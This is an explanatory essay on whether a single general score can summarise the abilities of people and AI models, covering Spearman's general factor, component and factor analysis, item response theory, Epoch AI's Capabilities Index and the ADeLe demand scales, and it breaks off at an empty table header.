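# Whether one score can describe task skill and AI progress, and what human-in-the-loop work shows

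## How many test results are reduced to one score

Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, have argued for more than a century about whether a person's results on different tests reflect one general ability, several separate skills, or a general ability with narrower ones beneath it. Researchers now ask the same about AI systems, which developers test on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of mathematics problems, programming tasks or exam questions, with a rule for scoring the answers. The question matters because people like to describe a mind, or the state of a technology, with a single figure, such as an IQ score or the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI fits to each AI model's results on many benchmarks.

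Both start from a score matrix, a table of results with test-takers (people or AI systems) as rows and tasks or benchmarks as columns. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this table a response matrix in a textbook on AI evaluation. Real score matrices are large and have many missing results. The one in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and 14 benchmarks. More than half of its cells are empty, largely because the oldest models were never tested on the newest benchmarks. An invented matrix with four test-takers and three tasks is enough to introduce the problem.

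| Test-taker | Spelling | Algebra | Coding | Coding, if B and C trade scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 35 | 20 |
| C | 65 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

With the original coding scores, A beats B, B beats C and C beats D on every task, so the four averages (70, 58, 42 and 30) are enough to reproduce all three rankings. If B and C trade coding scores, as in the last column, no single number for each can rank the four correctly on every task, because B would need a higher number than C for algebra and a lower one for coding. The averages for B and C become 53 and 47, which gives the correct order for spelling and algebra but the wrong order for coding.

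A dimension is one independent direction in which test-takers differ. The original rankings need only one dimension, but after the trade they need at least two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, calls the condition for a single order "single cancellation". Under this condition, a model that outperforms another on any item must not do worse than it on any other item. Actual scores are partly luck, so one swap between two close rivals may mean nothing. Luck is easier to account for with AI systems than with people, because an evaluator can ask a model the same question many times and estimate its chance of success, whereas a person normally meets each question once.

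### Spearman's correlations

The idea of a general ability behind all test results goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he tested how small a difference in pitch 33 boys at a preparatory school could hear. Practice improves this ability, so he based his main results on the 22 boys taking music lessons. He compared their pitch ranks with their standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music. He used the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when those who do well on one test tend to do well on the other.

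Six measures make fifteen pairs, and all fifteen correlations were positive. The lowest was 0.40, between pitch discrimination and music, and the highest was 0.83, between classics and French; the mean is 0.61. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold. To explain it, Spearman proposed that all the tests draw in different degrees on "some common fundamental Function". This was later called the general factor, the single latent quantity (one that nobody can observe directly) that accounts for most of what all the tests share.

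A loading is how strongly a test depends on a factor. Spearman's paper gives an early list of loadings, with correlations with general intelligence of 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores) that comes from the factor. About half of the differences in music rankings therefore came from general intelligence, and the rest came from something specific to music.

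These figures depend heavily on corrections. Noise in tests makes their scores correlate less than the abilities behind them, so Spearman divided the observed correlations by a term for each test's agreement with itself. The corrected correlation between sensory and intellectual ability among these boys was 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1. He averaged it with 0.96 from another method and reported a correlation of precisely 1.00. That precision is hard to take seriously with 22 boys, and Spearman did write that his general law needed far more corroboration. The positive correlations between tests have held up much better. Krakauer's review of the later literature describes them as robust across test batteries, populations and cultures.

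Still, a positive manifold does not guarantee that every task ranks people in the same order. In the invented matrix, after B and C trade coding scores, the three correlations between tasks are all positive (0.99, 0.74 and 0.68), but no single score can give the order of the four test-takers on every task. Spearman found the same in the school, where the best musician was far from the top intellectually. He also compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, and estimated that about 26% of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair rather than part of the general factor.

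### Components and factors

Two statistical methods are mainly used to summarize such correlations, and writers often treat them as interchangeable. One of them, principal component analysis, combines the test scores into weighted sums called components. The analyst usually rescales each test first to have a variance of 1, so p tests have a total variance of p. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across test-takers. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no variance is left. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue.

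When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the first eigenvalue follows from simple addition. The tests are then interchangeable, so the best weights are equal. Each row of the correlation matrix contains a single 1, for the test's correlation with itself, and p − 1 copies of r. Multiplying the matrix by a column of ones therefore returns the same column, stretched by the row total:

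first eigenvalue = 1 + (p − 1)r

If four tests all correlate at r = 0.6, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, which is 70% of the total variance of 4. The other three components each have an eigenvalue of 1 − r = 0.4.

Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula works well with their mean. Krakauer computed components for four benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding) within successive periods of AI development. For eight models from 2023 and early 2024, the mean correlation was 0.90. The formula puts the first component's share of the variance at 92.5%, and Krakauer reports 92%. For four models from late 2024 and 2025, the mean was 0.43, for which the formula gives 57% and Krakauer reports 64%. The reported share is higher because, when correlations are unequal, the first component gives more weight to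 the tests that correlate most strongly with the others. Applying the formula to the mean therefore gives a lower bound. Samples of eight and four models are too small to support much beyond this arithmetic.

The formula also shows that a large percentage "explained" by a first component can mislead, because the figure depends partly on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6, the first component explains 80% of the variance with two tests, 70% with four and 62% with twenty. With four uncorrelated tests, it would still explain 25%, because each of the four components explains an equal share.

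Factor analysis separates the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to each. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes this as x = Lf + e, where x is a test-taker's list of scores, f the factors, L the loadings and e a remainder for each test. With a single factor, each score is its loading times the factor, plus its remainder. Principal component analysis in effect sets e to zero and treats all variance as shared. This assumption is doubtful for benchmarks, because the wording of a prompt or the required answer format can shift a language model's score on one benchmark for reasons unrelated to ability. Factor analysis can assign such effects to e, while principal component analysis includes some of them in the component.

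The four tests that correlate at 0.6 show the difference. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so if the loadings are equal, each is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. The factor then accounts for 60% of the variance, and the other 40% is specific to the individual tests. The first component accounted for 70% because it included 10 percentage points of test-specific variance.

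Loadings also need to be compared with care, because authors report them on different scales. Krakauer calls the first component a "G-factor" and gives loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 for a set of five benchmarks. These are weights whose squares must sum to 1, so five equal weights would each be 0.447, and they can't be compared directly with Spearman's 0.99. Converted to correlations with the component, which held 90% of the variance, they are about 0.95.

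Neither method can identify which abilities produced the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that two related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability plus narrower ones.

### From single questions to an ability

Components and factors usually start from total scores. Item response theory starts lower down, with single questions, and gives the chance of success from a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) carries its vocabulary over to AI: the language model is the test-taker, a benchmark question is the item, and the score of the model's answer is the response. The two-parameter model has the form

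P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where P is the chance of a correct answer and a is the discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. Suppose a question has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, and a test-taker has ability 1.5. The gap is 1, the exponent is −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and P is 1/1.135, or 88%. A test-taker with ability 0.5 would have an even chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the abler test-taker's chance would fall to 62%, since success on such a question depends only loosely on ability. Kearns also gives a three-parameter version with a floor for lucky guesses. With four answer options the floor is 25%, and the 88% becomes 91%.

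If every question has the same discrimination, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. In that case, as *Models* shows, the number of correct answers contains all the information the responses give about ability, so reporting an average loses none of it. If discriminations differ, a correct answer to a more discriminating question should count for more. The Rasch model also lets an evaluator compare test-takers who answered different questions, provided that the questions' difficulties are known and the model fits. This is especially useful when most cells in the score matrix are empty.

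The resulting scale has no natural zero. Differences in ability are meaningful, but a model with ability 2 is not twice as able as one with ability 1, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to the textbook says that Rasch and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well. That is encouraging for the use of a single scale, but these models assume a single ability, and a reasonable fit does not establish that there is only one.

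### One dimension, one difficulty, one useful number

Tasks can have a single order of difficulty even when test-takers have no single order of ability. People often move from the claim that test-takers differ on one dimension, which concerns the rows of the score matrix, to the claim that tasks have one order of difficulty, which concerns the columns. After B and C trade coding scores in the invented matrix, the test-takers have no single order of ability, but everyone still does best at spelling and worst at coding.

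A single score can rank test-takers without error even when the harder question for one is the easier question for another. Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but the first has discrimination 2 and the second has discrimination 0.5. A test-taker of ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering the first correctly and a 62% chance on the second. For a test-taker of ability −1, the chances are 12% and 38%. The abler test-taker does better on both questions, but finds the first easier than the second, while the other finds it harder.

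Whether the average score is useful depends on the purpose. After the trade, it still gives the right winner in 17 of the matrix's 18 comparisons (six pairs of test-takers on three tasks). That may be enough for a forecaster who wants a rough ranking, but an employer using it to choose between B and C for a coding job would pick the wrong one. A clean single ranking does not guarantee a useful score either. *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with questions copied from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings barely change between runs, but the top models are those that had the site in their training data, so the score measures memory for published solutions.

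Human-in-the-loop work may add to the evidence from test scores on how skills are related. In such work, a person supplies a judgement, correction or decision in a process that a machine otherwise runs, as when an editor corrects a machine translation before publication. This work shows which judgements organisations still pay people to make when a machine does the rest. The evidence is indirect, because an organisation may also pay for someone to take responsibility for the result.

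## The case for a single general ability

Spearman proposed that his schoolboys' marks were correlated because every test draws on one ability. Researchers who apply the same idea to AI make one or more of three claims. The empirical claim is that systems better at one task tend to be better at all the others. The causal claim is that one ability produces this pattern and grows as developers build larger models and train them on more data. The practical claim is that one number per system is therefore enough to compare systems and forecast what later ones will do.

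Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If developers improved many unrelated skills at the same time, scores would rise together without a common ability causing it, and a single number might still forecast well. The view also allows some tasks to depend on the general ability more than others, and some systems to have specialities. But those specialities must be small compared with the differences in general ability, so that someone who knows a system's overall score learns little more from its separate results.

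### Language models as test-takers

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed language models much as psychologists analyse people. They started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many were close variants of one another, which could inflate the correlations between test scores, so the researchers removed likely duplicates by clustering and by comparing names and sizes, which left 591 models. The 12 tests covered commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

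All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. In people the mean is usually between 0.45 and 0.50. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. A test that combined algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading, 0.96.

Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Language models don't tire, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests are less noisy. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also similar to one another. None measured spatial ability, memory span or speed, and nine of the 12 came from a single multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU. The three tests of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they are close to one test counted three times. Still, the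 verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of IQ tests, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so the narrow range of tests probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

A general factor on its own did not fit the data well. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. The model they accepted has a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor is much stronger than the narrower one, which supports the single-ability view, but the narrower factor is not zero.

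The study also bears on the causal claim. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, so size accounts for less than a third of the differences between models. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off, and then climbed slowly. The study had no data on other likely causes, such as the amount and quality of training text.

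Ilić and Gignac doubt that their factor is intelligence. An intelligence test is supposed to pose new problems, but a language model may have been trained on many similar ones. They recall that after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving computers new IQ tests without letting their makers add data or programs for those tests. It is uncertain whether today's models meet that standard, so Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement. The difference matters for forecasting because a student who studies hard for every exam also gets correlated marks, but those marks are a poor guide to how the student would do in a subject they haven't studied.

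### Forecasting from a few capabilities

A stronger test of the view is to predict strong models' scores from those of weaker ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trains by one recipe at several sizes. They computed principal components from the models' scores on eight benchmarks, which covered areas including general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Each model's scores on these three components gave its position in what they call a capability space.

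They then compared the positions with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Within a family, the relation was close to a straight line:

capability ≈ efficiency × log(compute) + starting level

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. Model families differ in their starting level and in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but they share the same capability space. Within families, compute accounted for over 90% of the variance in the first component, which is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. This held even for families trained mainly on code.

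Finally, Ruan and colleagues used the capability space to predict results on other tasks. Earlier researchers had called some tasks "emergent" because success on them seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. For two of these, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve to 47 models trained with relatively little compute and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. These predictions were much more accurate than those made from compute alone. The team also used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, whose results on the emergent tasks the curves predicted well.

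This is good evidence that a few numbers can forecast many results, but weaker evidence that one number can. The forecasts used three components because three predicted best in most of the experiments. Programming scores had a large weight in the forecasts for agents, which were tested on very few held-out models.

The work is now dated because it did not cover reasoning models, which do a large amount of computation to work through a problem before replying and which took the lead from late 2024. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the trend in their own capability score would have been slightly too low for the following year. Their score, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, reduces capabilities to a single dimension and needs no data on compute, which companies often keep secret.

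### How Epoch AI builds its index

No one benchmark can track progress for long. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which funded the paper, therefore put many benchmarks on a common scale. Their formula has the same shape as the two-parameter model in item response theory, but it predicts a model's percentage on a whole benchmark instead of its chance on a single question:

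score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope, which takes the place of discrimination, depends on how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that questions of equal difficulty separate models sharply but only within a narrow range of ability, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range less precisely.

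Whole-benchmark scores are much easier to find than answers to individual questions, but using them makes the result depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count about twice as much.

The paper's score matrix has 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of its cells are empty. Models scored on two benchmarks provide the link between them. As an invented example, suppose the old benchmark has slope 1 and difficulty 0.

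| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 50% | 3 |

Based on the old scores, P has a capability of 1 and Q has a capability of 2. Only a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3 reproduce both of their scores on the new benchmark. P's score alone would not have been enough, because many combinations of slope and difficulty give a score of 12%. R scored 50% on the new benchmark, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty of 3, and it can be compared with models that took only the old benchmark.

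The real fit adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two benchmarks with no model in common can still be linked through a third benchmark that shares models with each. The results are less reliable when few scores connect the benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark results. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates changed little but more outliers appeared. The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat.

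Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party web page about the organisation of that name, Anthropic's scores are not comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the two sets.

The fit alone doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper settles this by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense reading test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses two models instead, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

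index = 130 + 20 × (capability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's) / (GPT-5's − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's)

A model halfway between the two gets 140. The choice of reference models affects only the numbers on the scale, not the ranking. Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, so a model's index can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

### A prediction and its uncertainty

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60. For WinoGrande the gap is 1.60 − 0 = 1.60, exp(−1.60) is about 0.202, and the predicted score is 1/1.202, or 83%. GPT-5 in its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%, only 10 percentage points higher on this easy benchmark.

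The example also exposes a flaw in the formula, which sets no minimum score for guessing, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice tests have one. Each WinoGrande question offers two answers, so guessing earns about 50%, but the formula predicts a lower score for any model with a capability below 0.

A model with one index value can score very differently on different benchmarks. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has an index of 142. It scored 78% on a practice version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. This gap is consistent with a single general ability because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, but that account would be hard to reconcile with a lower-index model regularly doing better on one of them.

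For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average (mean R² of 0.81). The capability score also tracked time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human time that a system can complete at a stated rate, better than most single benchmarks did. Ho and colleagues checked whether developers had inflated their results by training for the benchmarks they advertise. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 higher on benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported than on benchmarks that none had. That gap is about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large.

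To estimate uncertainty, the paper moves one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the total error of the fit rises by 5%, and uses the distance moved as the error bar. The bar shows how tightly the data constrain the value, but it doesn't give the probability that the true value lies within it, and its length depends on the choice of 5% as the threshold.

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI now treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. Scores can vary most around 50% and less near 0% and 100%, so a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50% has one of 6 points at 90%. The fit gives many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and Epoch AI converts each set to the index scale separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are set to 130 and 150 each time, so they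 have no error bars, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI calculates these intervals assuming a single ability, so they don't include the possibility that one number is the wrong kind of summary.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI has also tested the empirical claim more directly, by comparing benchmarks in pairs. It used 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common between every pair, and computed rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate skills, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

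Five shared models is a very small sample. Even if two benchmarks were unrelated, their rank correlation across five models would be 0.7 or more 12% of the time (in 14 of the 120 possible orders). A median over many pairs of benchmarks is steadier than the correlation for any one pair, but the same few models appear in many pairs, so their peculiarities don't cancel out.

Release dates cause a larger problem, as Epoch AI warns. Almost any benchmark will rank models released years apart in the same order. Suppose three models from 2019 and three from 2025 take two tests. All the newer models beat all the older ones on both tests, but within each year the two tests rank the three models in opposite orders. The rank correlation is −1 within each year but +0.54 across all six models. The time-horizon results in Epoch AI's data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released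 in 2025, so high correlations with them are unsurprising. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so differences in ranking are more likely to show up there.

A single general ability that grows over time would produce this pattern, but so would many separate skills that developers improve in the same years. The study of 591 models is less exposed to this problem because developers had submitted half of the models in its larger starting sample within about 100 days of one another. However, its models differed greatly in size, which can inflate correlations in the same way.

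The index correlates with the individual benchmarks at a median of 0.90, but this adds little support because Epoch AI calculates the index from those benchmarks.

### What would count against it

The clearest evidence against the empirical claim would be models of similar age and size that ranked in unrelated orders on coding, mathematics and vision, and kept those orders when retested. Correlations across several years would then no longer help anyone choose between current models. Ho and colleagues already found some reversals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation. They also write that a single number can't cleanly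 capture what models can do, and that they chose one for simplicity and to see whether it would be informative.

They invite others to build versions with several dimensions, and Epoch AI's own principal component analysis has found a second one. Extra dimensions can always fit existing scores at least as well, so the case for them depends on whether they predict new scores better and keep the same meaning when the models and benchmarks change. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) is a step towards such a test. It separates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests, and adds human results for comparison. Models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, a difference that one score would hide. But four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which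 moves the dates at which models overtake people by months or years, so the axes are not yet well established.

The best evidence against the causal claim would be training that repeatedly raised one skill by a large amount without changing the others. The practical claim can be tested with the separate indexes that Epoch AI already publishes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In Epoch AI's example, a model with a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model at 160. The general index would be enough if such gaps were mostly noise, but if they were large and lasting, forecasts of mathematical results based on it would be wrong in a predictable direction.

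Ilić and Gignac propose testing the general factor on a wider set of tasks, including memory span and processing speed. They avoided the name "artificial general intelligence" partly because they expect true artificial general intelligence to appear in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. By that standard, a factor that disappeared after spatial tests were added would not have been general.

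## The case for several skills, and the layered view

In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave 56 tests to 240 university students and concluded that he could describe their results without Spearman's general ability. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938) he proposed seven abilities instead: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He wanted each person to have a profile across these abilities, because two people with the same overall score may be good at different things.

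He could do without a general factor partly because more than one set of factors can produce the same correlations. Suppose two verbal tests and two numerical tests correlate at 0.58 with tests of the same kind and at 0.42 with tests of the other kind. Either pair of factors in this table reproduces those correlations.

| Test | First pair: verbal skill | First pair: number skill | Second pair: general ability | Second pair: words over numbers |
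|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.707 | 0.283 |
| Each numerical test | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.707 | −0.283 |

When two factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the two products. For a verbal and a numerical test, the first pair of factors gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The second pair gives 0.707 × 0.707 − 0.283 × 0.283, which is also 0.42. Psychologists call switching from one pair to the other a rotation. Testing more people would not show which pair is right, because both predict the same correlations. Thurstone preferred the rotation in which each test depends strongly on a few factors and hardly at all on the rest, because such factors are easier to interpret. Spearman re-analysed Thurstone's data in 1939 and found a general factor in them.

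Thurstone's choice to test students also favored his conclusion. Students differ less in general ability than the whole population does, which lowers the correlations between tests. When he later tested schoolchildren, the primary abilities correlated with each other, and he accepted that a general factor might lie behind them.

### Correlated scores without a common cause

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, accepted Spearman's correlations but denied that a general ability was needed to explain them. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice throws to generate scores that showed Spearman's pattern without any general ability behind them. He later described the mind as many small elements, or "bonds", and proposed that each test draws on a sample of them.

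Suppose there are 100 bonds, which vary independently from person to person and all by the same amount (a variance of 1). A test score is the sum of the bonds that the test uses, and each test draws 60 of the 100 at random. A second test will then pick up, on average, 60% of the first test's 60 bonds, so the two share 36. Each score has a variance of 60, and the shared bonds give the two scores a covariance of 36:

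correlation = 36 / 60 = 0.6

Two such tests must share at least 20 bonds, because 60 + 60 exceeds 100 by 20. Every pair therefore has an underlying correlation of at least 0.33, which guarantees a positive manifold. This doesn't require any bond to be common to all the tests. With ten tests, the pairs still correlate at about 0.6, but on average fewer than one bond appears in all ten (100 × 0.6¹⁰ is about 0.6).

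A factor analyst who knew nothing about the bonds would report a general factor with loadings of about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. This factor corresponds to a person's total over all 100 bonds, which also correlates with each test at 0.77. But the total is a summary of many separate causes. On Thomson's account, then, a single score can rank people fairly well and forecast their results on new tests even though no single cause produces the scores.

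His account can explain high correlations only if every test uses most of the mind. To reach the mean correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among language models, each test would have to draw on about 73 of the 100 bonds. It is then hard to say how the theory differs in practice from Spearman's.

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed another way for correlations to arise. In their model, known as mutualism, abilities start out unrelated but help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, for example, and reading adds to vocabulary. Each ability has its own limit, set by a person's genes and surroundings, and ends up above that limit by an amount that depends on the other abilities:

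final level = own limit + m × (level of the other ability)

In this two-ability version, m is the strength of the help. If the two limits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the final levels correlate at 2m / (1 + m²), which is again 0.6 when m = 1/3.

So a correlation of 0.6 may come from one general ability, from overlapping samples of bonds, or from abilities that helped each other develop. A single round of testing can't separate these explanations, but repeated testing might, because the last one, mutualism, implies that correlations start weak and strengthen as abilities grow.

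### A general factor with narrower ones beneath it

The American psychologist John Carroll kept both Spearman's general factor and Thurstone's separate ones. For *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) he re-analysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities he found in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span. The middle layer contains about eight broad ones, including reasoning, acquired knowledge, memory, visual perception and speed, and the top layer is a general factor.

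Later researchers merged this scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated fluid intelligence (solving new problems) from crystallised intelligence (using what one has learnt). They called the combined model the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and the ADeLe Team, a group of AI researchers, describes it as the dominant psychometric framework for human intelligence. Although the theory bears his name, Horn never accepted the general factor at the top.

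The layered view can also reproduce the correlations among the four invented tests. If each test has a loading of 0.65 on a general factor and 0.40 on a factor for its own kind, verbal or numerical, then two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.65² + 0.40² = 0.58, and two of different kinds at 0.65² = 0.42. The general factor accounts for 42% of the variance in each test, the narrower factor accounts for 16%, and the remaining 42% is specific to the test. The dispute is then about how much of the variance each kind of factor accounts for. The model Ilić and Gignac accepted for language models has this layered form.

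### Marking each question for what it demands

Each of these theories starts from correlations between test-takers. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead began with a list of abilities, measured how much of each ability a question demands, and only then looked at how language models did. Their method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published the work in April 2026, but the main results below come from the 2025 preprint.

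ADeLe has 18 scales.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
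| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality; volume |

The last two account for things other than ability that make a question hard or easy. Atypicality is how unlikely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, which matters because a model may remember the answer to a common one. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions take longer than one and leave more room for slips, but they need no more skill with numbers. A nineteenth figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

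For each scale, the researchers wrote a guide describing levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three example questions per level. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

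The levels are meant to have a fixed meaning. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues define them by how many people a group needs for there to be at least a 95% chance that someone in it answers correctly, which is 1,000 at level 3 and 10,000 at level 4. The preprint suggests level 4 for the "Sally-Anne" task, which requires realising that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although Anne has moved it. This example does not fit the definition, because most children can do the task by about the age of five.

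To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences, and it correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the share correct at each level would not change.

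Item response theory also separates ability from difficulty, but it usually estimates difficulty from the answers of many test-takers. In ADeLe the difficulty comes from the guides, so adding a new model can't change the abilities of the old ones. Scores at the top of the scale are partly guesswork, because there are few questions at level 5 or above and the curve-fitting assumes that every model would fail completely at an imaginary level 20. An ability of 6 or 7 therefore depends a good deal on that assumption.

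The 15 models in the study, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, had ability profiles of different shapes. Larger models did better on knowledge. Reasoning models, including some quite small ones, did better at logic and quantities, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. Some profiles cross, so which of two models is better depends on the ability, as the several-skills view predicts. The result for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

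ADeLe also gives some support to Thomson's suspicion that tests correlate because they overlap. One benchmark of civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but answering them also requires considerable competence on nearly all the other scales. If most benchmarks mix abilities like this, their scores would correlate even if the underlying abilities were separate.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

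A profile is more convincing if it can predict results that weren't used to build it. In the preprint's example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model should fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

For their main test, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for each model. Each forest takes a question's 19 demand figures and estimates the chance that the model answers correctly. They compared these forests with two predictors that use the question's wording. One was a random forest that received the average of the question's word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The other was a small Llama model trained on the full text.

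The measure is AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The reported scores are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand marks | Word vectors | Trained Llama |
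|---|---|---|---|
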